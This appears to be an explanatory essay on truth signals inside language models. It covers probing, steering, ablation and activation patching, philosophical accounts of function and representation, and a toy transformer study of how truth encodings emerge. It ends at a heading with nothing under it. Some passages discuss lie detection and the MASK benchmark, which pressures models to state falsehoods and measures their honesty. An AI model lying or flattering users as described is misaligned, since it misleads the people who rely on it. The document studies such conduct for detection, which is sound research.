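# What truth-tracking mechanisms in trained neural networks do, and how training changes them

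## Background: how a language model is trained and how its insides are examined

A truth-tracking mechanism in a language model is a part of the model whose internal state depends on whether a statement is true. Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by predicting it piece by piece. While processing a sentence, a model computes many intermediate numbers, and several research groups have found that a simple calculation on those numbers can often separate true sentences from false ones. This correlation does not establish what the signal does inside the model, if anything, or why training produced it.

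Suppose a signal inside a model is high for "Paris is in France" and low for "Paris is in Poland". The model may use the signal to choose an answer, or for another purpose, such as guessing whether the text comes from an encyclopedia or a joke page. The signal may also be a side effect that doesn't influence the output. Or it may track something that usually goes with truth. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that in any usable set of test sentences, the true ones will also tend to be easy to verify online or believed by most Westerners. Anyone building a lie detector on the signal needs to know which of these possibilities holds, because a detector that follows popular opinion will label popular misconceptions as true.

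Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare decoding information from a network to reading ripples in a pond. If someone throws in block letters that spell a word, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use the word. They report that, under mainstream philosophical theories, a representation must carry information about a feature, influence behaviour in a way that bears on the task, and be capable of misrepresenting the feature. Decoding a signal establishes only that the information is there. To learn more, researchers have to change the signal and observe the effect on the output, and for that they need to know how the network's parts connect.

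### The parts of a transformer

The networks discussed here are transformers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the transformer as the standard design for GPT, Gemini and Claude, although OpenAI has not disclosed the details of GPT-4 and GPT-5. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector computed at a given layer and token position. Activations change with every input, but the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while the model is in use.

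Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. In the prompt "New Orleans is in", an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, it brings information about "New" and "Orleans" to the position of "in", where the model must predict the next word. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes its own weights for how much information to take from the current and earlier positions. The feed-forward step works on each position separately. Each of its many neurons responds to some pattern in that position's vector and contributes a vector of its own in proportion to how strongly it responds.

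Both steps add their results to the vector that was already there. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes this as

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^{l}$ is the activation for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is what the attention heads add and $f_i^{l}$ is what the feed-forward step adds. With vectors of only two numbers, an incoming (1, 0), an attention output of (0, 2) and a feed-forward output of (1, −1) give (2, 1), and the next layer starts from there. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. It is the only channel by which components pass information across layers and positions, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) puts it, so a signal that one layer adds is available to later layers unless something cancels it.

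After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. For "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one.

### What each stage of training rewards

Training starts with next-token prediction. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Suppose the passage begins "The capital of Australia is", and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.3. If the author wrote "Canberra", the penalty is about 0.5. If the author mistakenly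 wrote "Sydney", the penalty is about 1.2 and the adjustment makes "Sydney" more likely, because training rewards agreement with the text. A model with only this training is called a base model, and it completes text rather than following instructions.

All training after that is called post-training. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning the model on instructions paired with responses they consider good. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that the training objective is still next-token prediction. The model is now rewarded for imitating the chosen responses, which are true to the extent that whoever wrote or selected them was right.

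The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rank several outputs for the same prompt. Developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict those rankings, and then adjust the language model so that its outputs score highly with the reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied this method to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. The language model is rewarded for outputs that the reward model predicts people will prefer.

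People often prefer accurate answers, but human raters also favour responses that agree with them, according to the summary of earlier work in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that reward models learn annotators' preference for confident, fluent answers over hedged ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and evaluation also reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, as an exam does when a blank earns nothing and a lucky guess earns a mark.

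None of these stages rewards truth as such. Reinforcement learning on problems with a checkable answer, such as mathematics, comes closer, but it rewards matching an answer key, and only where there is one. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a model could still track truth as a means to another goal. They point out that evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in some domains some of the time. Similarly, representing where cities are helps a language model predict a great deal of text.

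### Truth, belief and honest report

Suppose a model falsely tells a user that the capital of Australia is Sydney, rather than Canberra. Whether this is an honest mistake depends on what the model believes.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a model's belief as its answer to a factual question when nothing in the prompt pressures it to lie, provided that its answers to related questions agree. They first give the model a reason to say something false and record what it states. They then ask about the same proposition three times in neutral terms, adding two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no proposition. If the neutral answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. They measure accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts, and honesty by comparing the statement with the belief. This gives four cases for the Australian example.

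| Answer under neutral questions | Statement to the user | Is the statement true? | Is the report honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | Sydney | No | Yes |
| Canberra | Sydney | No | No |
| Canberra | Canberra | Yes | Yes |
| Sydney | Canberra | Yes | No |

The odd-looking case in the last row could easily happen, for instance if a model has learned the wrong capital for a country but repeats the correct one given by a user. A benchmark that only counts correct answers would score that answer as correct.

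Ren and colleagues define lying as stating something other than the belief with the intent that the listener accept it. They build that intent into their test scenarios but do not check for it in each case. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt more generally that anyone can find stable beliefs in a language model from behaviour alone. They would look for an internal representation of truth, meaning a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and whose tag the model uses to work out its output. The behavioural test and the internal one could disagree about the same model, so "the model believes" can mean no more in a given study than that study's test supports.

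### Tools for reading and changing activations

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the tools work. Suppose two true statements produce the activations (4, 2) and (2, 4), and two false ones produce (2, 0) and (0, 4). Neither number alone separates the groups, because a first number of 2 and a second number of 4 each occur in both.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that combines the numbers in an activation using fixed weights. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses a difference-of-means probe, which subtracts the average activation for false statements, here (1, 2), from the average for true ones, (3, 3). The result, (2, 1), is a candidate truth direction. The probe scores a statement by multiplying each number in its activation by the matching number in the direction and adding the products. The true statements score 10 and 8, the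 false ones both score 4, and the average of all four scores is 6.5. A new statement with activation (3, 4) scores 10, which is 3.5 above the average. The logistic function converts 3.5 to 0.97, so the probe classifies the statement as true.

Researchers often prefer linear probes because a more flexible probe can learn the task by itself. Davies and Khakzar (2024) warn in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that an expressive probe can memorise almost any labelling given enough data, in which case its accuracy reflects the probe more than the model. One check is to measure how well the same probe does when trained on shuffled labels. But even if a probe passes this check, its accuracy shows only a correlation. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) make this point about probing in general in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

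Steering goes a step further. It adds a multiple of a chosen vector to an activation and lets the rest of the network run on the result:

$$x' = x + \alpha\theta$$

For the false statement at (2, 0), steering along the direction $\theta$ = (2, 1) with strength $\alpha$ = 1 gives a new activation of (4, 1). Its score is 9, the same as the average for the true statements. If the model now labels the statement true, the direction can influence its answer. The direction may not have this influence without steering, though, and a larger $\alpha$ makes the result weaker evidence that it does, because a large push can produce activations that no ordinary text would produce.

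Ablation removes part of a model's internal activity to test whether its performance gets worse. Zero ablation replaces the activation (3, 4) with (0, 0), and mean ablation replaces it with the average over the data set, (2, 2.5). One can also remove only the part that lies along the truth direction, which leaves (−1, 2), with a score of 0. This is well below the score of either false statement, so a model that relied on the direction might treat the ablated statement as clearly false, when the aim was to remove any indication of whether it is true or false. For similar reasons, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. They also describe backup components, which do little until an ablation disables the usual ones and then partly compensate for them.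 A small effect from ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component was unimportant.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another run of the same model. Marks and Tegmark use a prompt with some labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and a second prompt that is identical except that Toronto replaces Chicago. They save the activations from the Toronto run, then run the Chicago prompt with the activation at one layer and position replaced by the saved one, and measure how far the output moves from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". If the logit for "TRUE" minus the logit for "FALSE" is 3 in the Toronto run and −2 in the Chicago run, a patch that raises the difference in the Chicago run to 2 closes four fifths of the gap.

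The patch carries over every difference between the two prompts at that position. Early in the network, at the city's name, the difference may simply be the city, so swapping Chicago for Toronto could change the verdict without changing any representation of truth. Copying an activation from the Toronto run into the Chicago run tests whether it is sufficient to produce the answer "TRUE", while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary for that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these are different tests. If either of two components can produce the answer alone, disrupting one has no effect, and if both are needed, restoring one has no effect.

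They also recommend measuring logit differences rather than probabilities, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But logit differences can also mislead, because a patch that merely damages the model can reduce its preference for "FALSE" and look like a partial success. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) therefore recommends that auditors repeat patching experiments with other measures, prompts and random seeds.

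### Scoring a detector with AUROC

Studies of probes and lie detectors often report an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a probe gives three true statements the scores 9, 7 and 4, and three false ones the scores 6, 3 and 2. The probe orders eight of the nine possible pairs correctly, missing only the pair with the true statement at 4 and the false one at 6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.0. A value well below 0.5 means that the scores do help separate true statements from false ones, but the false ones tend to score higher.

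The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is computed without the threshold that a deployed detector needs. With a threshold of 5, the probe above classifies four of the six statements correctly. If all six scores rise by 5 on a new kind of text, the AUROC is still 0.89, but every score is now above the threshold, so the probe classifies all six statements as true.

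## What it means for a mechanism to have the function of tracking truth

Probing, steering and activation patching can show what a signal correlates with and what changes when someone alters it. Whether tracking truth is the signal's function also depends on what a function is. Hearts reliably pump blood and make a thumping noise, but most people would say that only pumping is their function. Philosophers of biology have two main ways of explaining the difference, and a mechanism in a trained network can have the function of tracking truth on one account but not the other.

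### Present contribution and past selection

In *Functional Analysis* (1975), Robert Cummins explains a capacity of a whole system, such as circulating blood, by what the system's parts do. A part's causal-role function is its contribution to that capacity, so it depends on which capacity one chooses to explain. The heart's function is to pump when explaining circulation, but to make a noise when explaining how a doctor can diagnose heart disease with a stethoscope. Critics find this account too permissive, but it suits the study of networks because a researcher can pick a capacity, such as labelling statements true or false, and test what a part contributes to it without knowing how the model was trained.

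Larry Wright's *Functions* (1973) says that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, so pumping is their function and making noise is not. In Christopher Boorse's counterexample, a leaking hose in a laboratory releases gas that knocks out the scientist who was about to repair it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, but nobody would call that its function. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoid this result by requiring a history of selection. On their accounts, a trait's selected-effect function is roughly the effect for which selection favoured earlier instances of the trait, and the leak has no such history.

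Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *A Modern History Theory of Functions* (1994), argues that a trait's function is the effect that explains why selection has recently maintained it, whatever explains its origin. Feathers, for example, may first have kept animals warm and only later helped them fly. The difference between a trait's origin and its recent maintenance matters for language models because they go through several stages of training with different rewards.

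### Training as a kind of selection

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the selected-effect account also applies to networks. Training minimises a loss, the penalty for bad outputs, and they take the function of an arrangement of weights to be its role in reducing that loss. They don't think it matters that mutations are random while training moves weights in the direction that lowers the loss, because both processes create a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal pursuit of it. Another difference is that natural selection works on populations, while training revises a single network. Harding observes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that models are selected too, since the less successful ones soon fall out of use.

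*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) uses a fictional program, SmartCredit, to illustrate why training history might matter. SmartCredit gives a loan applicant a score of 550. Its developers trained it to match human assessors' scores in millions of old cases. With different training data, the same starting network could have become a program for evaluating political affiliation. The applicant can look at every weight without learning from them why 550 is an assessment of her creditworthiness.

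To apply the account to a truth signal, we need to know which of its effects lowered the loss. Suppose that removing the signal from a base model raises the average next-token loss from 2.00 to 2.03, mostly on encyclopedia articles. That would be evidence that pre-training, the stage of pure text prediction, favoured the signal because it helped to predict factual text. Now suppose that removing the signal during RLHF does not change the reward. If function depends on the original history of selection, the signal still has its pre-training function, but on Godfrey-Smith's modern-history version, RLHF has done nothing to maintain that function. If the signal instead raises the reward by helping the model predict which claims a user will dispute, then helping with that prediction becomes its modern-history function.

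A mechanism's survival is weaker evidence that it has a function in a network than in an animal. In animals, mutations tend to degrade a trait that selection no longer maintains, which is one explanation for why some cave fish are blind. In a network, a weight that doesn't affect the loss mostly stays the same unless the developers use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step. A truth signal may therefore survive RLHF only because nothing in RLHF acted on it.

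### When a mechanism can malfunction

A stopped heart still has the selected-effect function of pumping, because earlier hearts were selected for pumping, so it is failing to perform its function. Cummins's definition requires that a part be able to make its contribution, so a stopped heart has no pumping function and can't fail to perform it. His defenders can say that the heart falls short of what hearts normally do, but they then need a standard of normality that his definition doesn't provide.

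Suppose a model has a reliable truth signal, and fine-tuning on flattering answers makes the signal high for anything the user asserts. On the causal-role account, the signal's role has changed. If its function comes from pre-training, it is malfunctioning. On the modern-history version, it may be working properly. If fine-tuning favoured the new response because it helped the model agree with users, the signal's function is now to help the model agree. To tell whether fine-tuning broke the mechanism or gave it a new function, a developer needs to know what the fine-tuning rewarded.

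A mechanism can also produce errors without being broken. Harding distinguishes errors caused by a fault in the layers that produce an activation from errors that occur when those layers work as usual but the inputs have changed. For instance, a signal that developed on encyclopedia articles might be high for a falsehood written in the same style. Philosophers disagree about whether errors of the second kind are misrepresentations, and Harding notes that followers of Neander's early account usually deny that they are.

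### Chance copies and by-products

Suppose a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained model. Both models would give the same answers, and every probe and patch would give the same results on both. But on the selected-effect account, the randomly generated model's truth signal would have no function, because no training selected for it. In Donald Davidson's Swampman example, lightning in a swamp creates a perfect replica of a man, which raises the same difficulty for minds.

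Defenders reply that a selected-effect function is partly a fact about origins, so it should differ where the origins differ, just as a perfect forgery of a banknote isn't money. The chance model still has all its causal-role functions, which are enough to predict its behaviour. I find the reply adequate for most purposes, though it means that nobody can determine a selected-effect function from the weights alone.

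A modest version of the case may well occur. Training starts from random weights, which may by luck contain a unit that responds more strongly to true statements than to false ones. If training then keeps the unit because it lowers the loss, the unit has a modern-history function from then on.

A signal can also correlate with truth only as a by-product of what training selected it for. Elliott Sober describes a toy that sorts balls by size, in which the smallest balls all happen to be green. The toy selects the green balls, but it selects them for being small. Training might similarly select a signal for tracking whether a sentence is typical of reference works, and a probe could then decode truth from it because reference works are mostly right. On the selected-effect account, tracking truth would not be the signal's function, even if the model later relied on it in situations that never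 came up in training.

Defenders can accept this, since the account is meant to separate what selection favoured from its by-products. If a later stage of training rewards the model for relying on the by-product, then the by-product gains a function under the modern-history version. The practical problem is harder to avoid, because researchers can't tell from a finished model which of its properties lowered the loss. They have to follow the model through training or retrain it on altered data, which is much easier with a small transformer than with a commercial model.

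### Flies, dark dots and rivals of truth

A frog snaps at flies, but it will also snap at a small dark pellet that moves past it. In the frog's ancestral environment most small, dark, moving things were flies, so "fly", "food" and "small, dark, moving thing" all fit the history of selection. Snapping at a pellet is a mistake if the state that triggers the snap represents flies, but not if it represents small, dark, moving things. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) illustrates Jerry Fodor's closely related disjunction problem with a horse that, in poor light, triggers the state that dogs usually trigger. The problem is to explain what makes that state represent a dog rather than a dog or a badly lit horse.

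Neander looks at what the mechanism responds to, and Goldstein and Levinstein report that she takes the corresponding state in toads to represent small, dark, moving objects. Millikan looks instead at what uses the state and what had to be true for that use to succeed. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when they caught something nutritious, so on her approach the state represents food.

A truth signal has rivals in the same way:

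- **What people often write.** "Humans use only ten per cent of their brains" is common and false.
- **What a credible speaker would say.** Good scientists may repeat a published result for years before someone finds the measurement error behind it.
- **What the user expects.** A user who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia expects the model to agree.

All three agree with truth on most statements, so most of the training data gives no reason to favour one over another. Neander's approach focuses on which one the signal follows when they differ. Millikan's approach focuses on what made the signal useful. Pre-training rewards matching the text, so on a conspiracy forum it helps to track what the members write, whether or not it is true. A truth signal could still be useful there, because other parts of the model may combine it with information about the kind of text, and so predict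 true statements in an encyclopedia and false ones on a joke page. If the same signal helps in both places, that success is better explained by the signal tracking truth than by it tracking what people write in either place.

Harding allows that there may be no fact about which of two properties the activations represent if the two always occur together in the training data and no intervention can separate them. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that theories based on use leave many such cases indeterminate, and that philosophers increasingly combine these theories with ones based on information.

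### Harding's conditions for representation

Harding turns these ideas into tests by proposing three conditions under which activations represent a property. She treats the conditions as building blocks for a theory rather than a complete definition.

The *information* condition requires the activations to carry information about the property. If $Z$ is whether a statement is true and $h$ is the activation, the information is

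$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about truth before seeing the activation and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With equal numbers of true and false statements, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. A probe's expected loss is never lower than the remaining uncertainty, so an expected loss of 0.2 bits guarantees at least 0.8 bits of information. Harding's test is therefore whether a probe succeeds on statements outside its training set.

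Requiring a mechanism to carry information about truth excludes activations that have nothing to do with truth, but not much else. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) compare a person who sees normally with one whose glasses flip the image. Both visual systems carry the same amount of information about where things are, yet the person with the glasses reaches the wrong way. The amount of information alone therefore gives no basis for calling that person's visual system mistaken.

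The *use* condition requires the system to use the information for its task. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Othello-GPT, a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes applied to the network's activations classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. In principle, a probe could have computed the board from a record of the moves in the activations, even if the network didn't use the board itself. But when the researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to fit that board, which is evidence that the network used the board information to predict moves.

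Harding's test for whether a network uses information about a property is to change the activation so that every plausible probe can extract less of that information, while leaving other information nearly unchanged. The output should then get worse in the expected way. If a model is completing "the man with the children", removing information about singular and plural should move it from 99% "is" and 1% "are" towards an even split. A change to 99% "was" would also be worse, but wouldn't be evidence that the model had used the information about number. Similarly, removing information about truth should make a model about equally likely to answer "true" or "false", and shouldn't make it write nonsense. The test excludes signals that the rest of the network doesn't use, and requiring the expected change helps avoid mistaking general damage for evidence of use.

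The *misrepresentation* condition requires that the activations be able to get the property wrong. Suppose a model judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. The researcher can test this by pushing the activation towards "noun" and checking whether the model becomes more likely to accept the sentence. For truth, one would take a statement that the model has mislabelled, correct the signal and see whether the answer improves. If it doesn't, the error probably lies elsewhere. This condition excludes activations that merely correlate with the property, because a mere correlate can't be wrong about it.

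The last condition is the most disputed. Harding holds that representation should explain a model's successes and misrepresentation should explain its failures. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that neither explains anything by itself, so a test for representation needn't mention misrepresentation. Herrmann and Levinstein consider the condition redundant for truth, because anything that represents statements as true or false could assign the wrong value.

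### Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief

A signal might represent truth in Harding's sense and still not be a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for belief, and a signal can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires the signal to be right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. This excludes signals that couldn't help explain the model's success, but a signal that tracks something other than truth can still meet the requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained to be accurate on sentences without negations. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

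*Coherence* requires the signal to be logically consistent and not to depend on how a claim is worded. If it is high for "Paris is in France", it should be low for the negation. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. For example, they can check that the signal isn't high for both "the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd" and "the number of stars in the Milky Way is even". But coherent signals can represent many things other than belief, including what is true in some imaginary world.

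*Uniformity* requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. A model fails this requirement if one direction works for cities and another for arithmetic. It might still track truth in some sense, but it wouldn't have a single representation of truth. Herrmann and Levinstein defend the requirement on practical grounds, since a detector is most useful on subjects where nobody knows the answers in advance, and there it has to generalise.

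*Use* requires the signal to guide the model's output as a belief would. For example, suppose a model is asked whether someone leaving the house in the rain should take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model switches its recommendation from the umbrella to the newspaper, that is evidence of use. A signal that affects the answer only when someone asks "true or false?" doesn't meet this requirement. A model can meet it without giving honest outputs, because a model that deceives also does better with true beliefs.

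### A model with three units

A toy model makes it easier to see what the tests can separate. Its task is to label statements true or false. The *truth unit* $t$ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The *copy* $k$ always has the same value as the truth unit. The *frequency unit* $f$ is +1 for statements that people often write and −1 for the rest. The model answers "true" when the following score is positive and "false" when it is negative:

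$$s = 2t + f$$

The formula doesn't include the copy because nothing uses it as input. Suppose there are 500 true and 500 false statements, and frequency agrees with truth for 950 of them. The other 50 are 25 common myths and 25 obscure truths. Ablating a unit here means setting it to its average value, which is 0.

| Test | Truth unit | Copy | Frequency unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when decoding truth, all 1,000 statements | 100% | 100% | 95% |
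| Accuracy when decoding truth, the 50 mismatched statements | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Score for a common truth after ablation (3 before) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Model's accuracy on the 50 after ablation (100% before) | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Ablation separates the truth unit from its copy, which no decoding test can do because the two always have the same value. The frequency unit differs from both on the mismatched statements, but a small random test could easily miss this, since the frequency unit has about a 36% chance of getting all of 20 statements right. Adding negations would help, because a sentence like "The capital of Australia is not Sydney" is true but rarely written.

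On ordinary statements, ablating the frequency unit lowers the score for a common truth, as it would if the unit represented truth, so the test doesn't show that the unit is a rival to the truth unit. Ablation on these statements also understates how much the truth unit matters, because without that unit the answer follows frequency and the model still gets 95% of the 1,000 statements right. The mismatched statements are the best ones for separating the two units by ablation.

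A difference-of-means probe on all three units gives the direction (2, 2, 1.8), but the output weights for those units are 2, 0 and 1. More than a third of each step along the probe's direction therefore goes into the second unit, which has no effect on the output. This is one way a probe can decode truth well but steer the answer poorly.

These tests don't explain why the truth unit is there. If the answer key used in training had marked common myths as true and obscure truths as false, training would have penalised the model on all 50 mismatched statements and pushed it towards relying on frequency. The output's reliance on the truth unit is therefore evidence that training rewarded truth, or something that agrees with truth on those 50 statements, such as the opinion of careful experts. The copy might be a by-product, or the output might have relied on it early in training and switched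 to the truth unit later. In the second case, the copy would have a function based on its original history, but no modern-history function and no causal role in the answer.

### Four questions for the cases

Experiments on real models rarely settle everything that the toy example does, but the same four questions apply to them.

1. **Can a probe decode truth?** The probe should work on statements outside its training set, including new subjects and negated sentences.
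2. **Does the model use the signal?** Changing the signal should change the output in the expected way, and by more than a random change of the same size does.
3. **Do the experiments exclude rivals?** They need statements on which truth differs from what people often write, what a credible speaker would say and what the user expects.
4. **Does training history explain the signal?** The best evidence comes from comparing models that differ only in their training data or reward, or from following one model through training to see when the signal appears and what it does for the loss at that stage.

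## A small transformer in which a truth signal arises

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, some with a single layer, on artificial data to find out why training produces a truth signal (*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*). They could work out from the weights how a network separated true statements from false ones, and could change the data and retrain to learn what made the separation appear.

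### The truth co-occurrence hypothesis

Pre-training rewards predicting text, so it will favour a truth signal only if the signal helps with prediction. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that it helps because true statements tend to appear near each other, as do false ones. They call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. Suppose a web page includes the claim that the moon landing was a hoax. A model whose internal signal marks that claim as false can assign a higher probability to a later claim that the Earth is flat.

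Ravfogel and colleagues looked for such clustering in a data set from *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which labels events mentioned in articles by whether they happened. They kept the 71,274 mentions whose labels were marked as certain, and 2.09% of these were "certain-false". If certain-false events were scattered at random, the probability that both events in a pair were certain-false would be 0.0209², or 0.00044. For pairs from the same article, the probability was 0.0009, about twice as high.

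This evidence is weaker than it looks, because annotators judged each event from the article alone, so "certain-false" means that the article says the event didn't happen. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a driver brakes but is unable to stop in time. The label for "stop" is certain-false, although the sentence may be accurate. A reliable article about a cancelled concert tour would contain many such events. The articles also come from Wikipedia (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *MAVEN*), so most of these labels probably mark negated events rather than false claims. The hypothesis is still plausible, since a page that promotes one conspiracy theory often promotes another, but the MAVEN-FACT figures don't measure how strongly false claims cluster.

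### What a network gains by inferring truth

The training data are artificial and satisfy the hypothesis by construction. Each example is a sequence of four tokens, $x\;y\;x'\;y'$, where $x$ and $x'$ are subjects and $y$ and $y'$ are their attributes. Every subject $x$ has one correct attribute, $g(x)$. With probability $\rho$, both attributes in a sequence are correct, as in "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Otherwise the data generator picks both at random, which might give "France Rome Japan Cairo". The sequences have no style or source that could indicate which are true, so a network can distinguish them only by comparing $y$ with $g(x)$.

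Suppose a network has memorised every correct attribute and must predict the last token after "France Rome Japan". If it ignores the first pair, the best it can do is to give Tokyo a probability of about $\rho$ and spread the remaining $1-\rho$ evenly over all the attributes. With a large number of attributes, $|\mathcal{A}|$, its average penalty in bits is

$$L_{\text{ignore}} = -\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2\frac{1-\rho}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

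A network that infers from the first pair whether the sequence is true pays nothing on true sequences, because it can be certain of Tokyo. On false sequences it pays $\log_2|\mathcal{A}|$, since no network can predict a random choice better than chance. Its average penalty is therefore

$$L_{\text{infer}} = (1-\rho)\log_2|\mathcal{A}|$$

Subtracting the second penalty from the first removes the number of attributes and leaves the gain from inferring truth:

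$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

This is the entropy of a biased coin. The gain is 1 bit per sequence at $\rho$ = 0.5, 0.72 bits at 0.8 and 0.08 bits at 0.99. At 0.99, over four fifths of the gain comes from the one sequence in a hundred that is false. On that sequence, a network that ignored the first pair would assign 99% probability to the correct attribute, and its loss would be 6.6 bits higher than necessary.

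### How the circuit works

Ravfogel and colleagues first analysed a network with one attention layer and no feed-forward step. They fixed its attention so that each position draws equally on itself and all earlier positions. They trained only the value matrix $W$, which determines what each token contributes through attention. Every token has one coordinate on the input side of the activation and another on the output side, where the values become logits. With 20 subjects, 20 attributes and $\rho$ = 0.8, training produced weights close to this pattern:

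$$We_x=-\alpha_1e_x+\beta_1u_{g(x)} \qquad We_y=\alpha_2e_{g^{-1}(y)}-\beta_2u_y$$

Here $e$ is a token's input coordinate, $u$ is its output coordinate, $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject that has attribute $y$, and all four coefficients are positive. "France" therefore adds to the output coordinate for Paris, its recalled attribute, and subtracts from its own input coordinate. "Paris" subtracts from its own output coordinate and adds to the input coordinate for France.

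After "France Paris" these contributions cancel, and they cancel completely if $\alpha_1=\alpha_2$ and $\beta_1=\beta_2$. After "France Rome" nothing cancels, because the four contributions fall on four different coordinates: France and Italy on the input side, Paris and Rome on the output side. Write $\zeta$ for the sum of what the subject and attribute contribute. Its squared length is $(\alpha_1-\alpha_2)^2+(\beta_1-\beta_2)^2$ for a matching pair and $\alpha_1^2+\alpha_2^2+\beta_1^2+\beta_2^2$ for a mismatched one, so

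$$\|\zeta_{\text{mismatch}}\|^2-\|\zeta_{\text{match}}\|^2=2(\alpha_1\alpha_2+\beta_1\beta_2)$$

A true pair always produces a shorter activation vector than a false pair. The network then applies layer normalisation, which most transformers use to keep activations at a stable size. Here it divides each activation by its own length, so it scales up everything in the activation after a true pair, including the prediction for the second subject, relative to the activation after a false pair.

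In this worked example, all four coefficients are 3, so each contribution is 1 after attention averages over three positions. The example ignores what the position markers add through $W$. At "Japan", after a true pair, the activation has only two non-zero coordinates, a 1 for Tokyo and a 1 that marks the position. After the false pair "France Rome", it has the same two non-zero coordinates and four more, each 1 or −1. The network multiplies the normalised values by about 9.1 before applying the softmax function to its 40 possible tokens.

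| | After "France Paris Japan" | After "France Rome Japan" |
|---|---|---|
| Length before normalisation | 1.41 | 2.45 |
| Value for Tokyo after normalisation | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Value for Paris after normalisation | 0 | 0.41 |
| Probability of Tokyo | 94% | 35% |
| Probability of Paris | under 1% | 35% |

The second prediction is far from ideal because the next attribute is random, so Paris is no more likely than any other. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that in this kind of network, the recalled attributes of the two subjects always tie after a false pair. But the flatter prediction leaves more probability for other tokens. If the next token is Cairo, the penalty is about 6.9 bits, compared with 9.4 bits if the prediction were as concentrated as it is after a true pair.

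Normalisation also makes the truth signal readable by a linear probe. Before normalisation, the activation is the sum of a part that depends on the subject and a part that depends on the attribute. The true pairs "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" contain the same subjects and attributes as the false pairs "France Rome" and "Italy Paris", so the activations of each set have the same total, and any linear probe must give both sets the same total score. No threshold can therefore separate the true pairs from the false ones. For example, if both true pairs scored above 5, the false pairs would also total more than 10, so at least one of them would score above 5.

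Dividing each activation by its own length breaks this equality. In the worked example, the coordinate that marks the position is 1 for both sequences before normalisation, but afterwards it is 0.71 for the true sequence and 0.41 for the false one. A threshold on that coordinate alone can then separate them.

### Memorisation first, truth later

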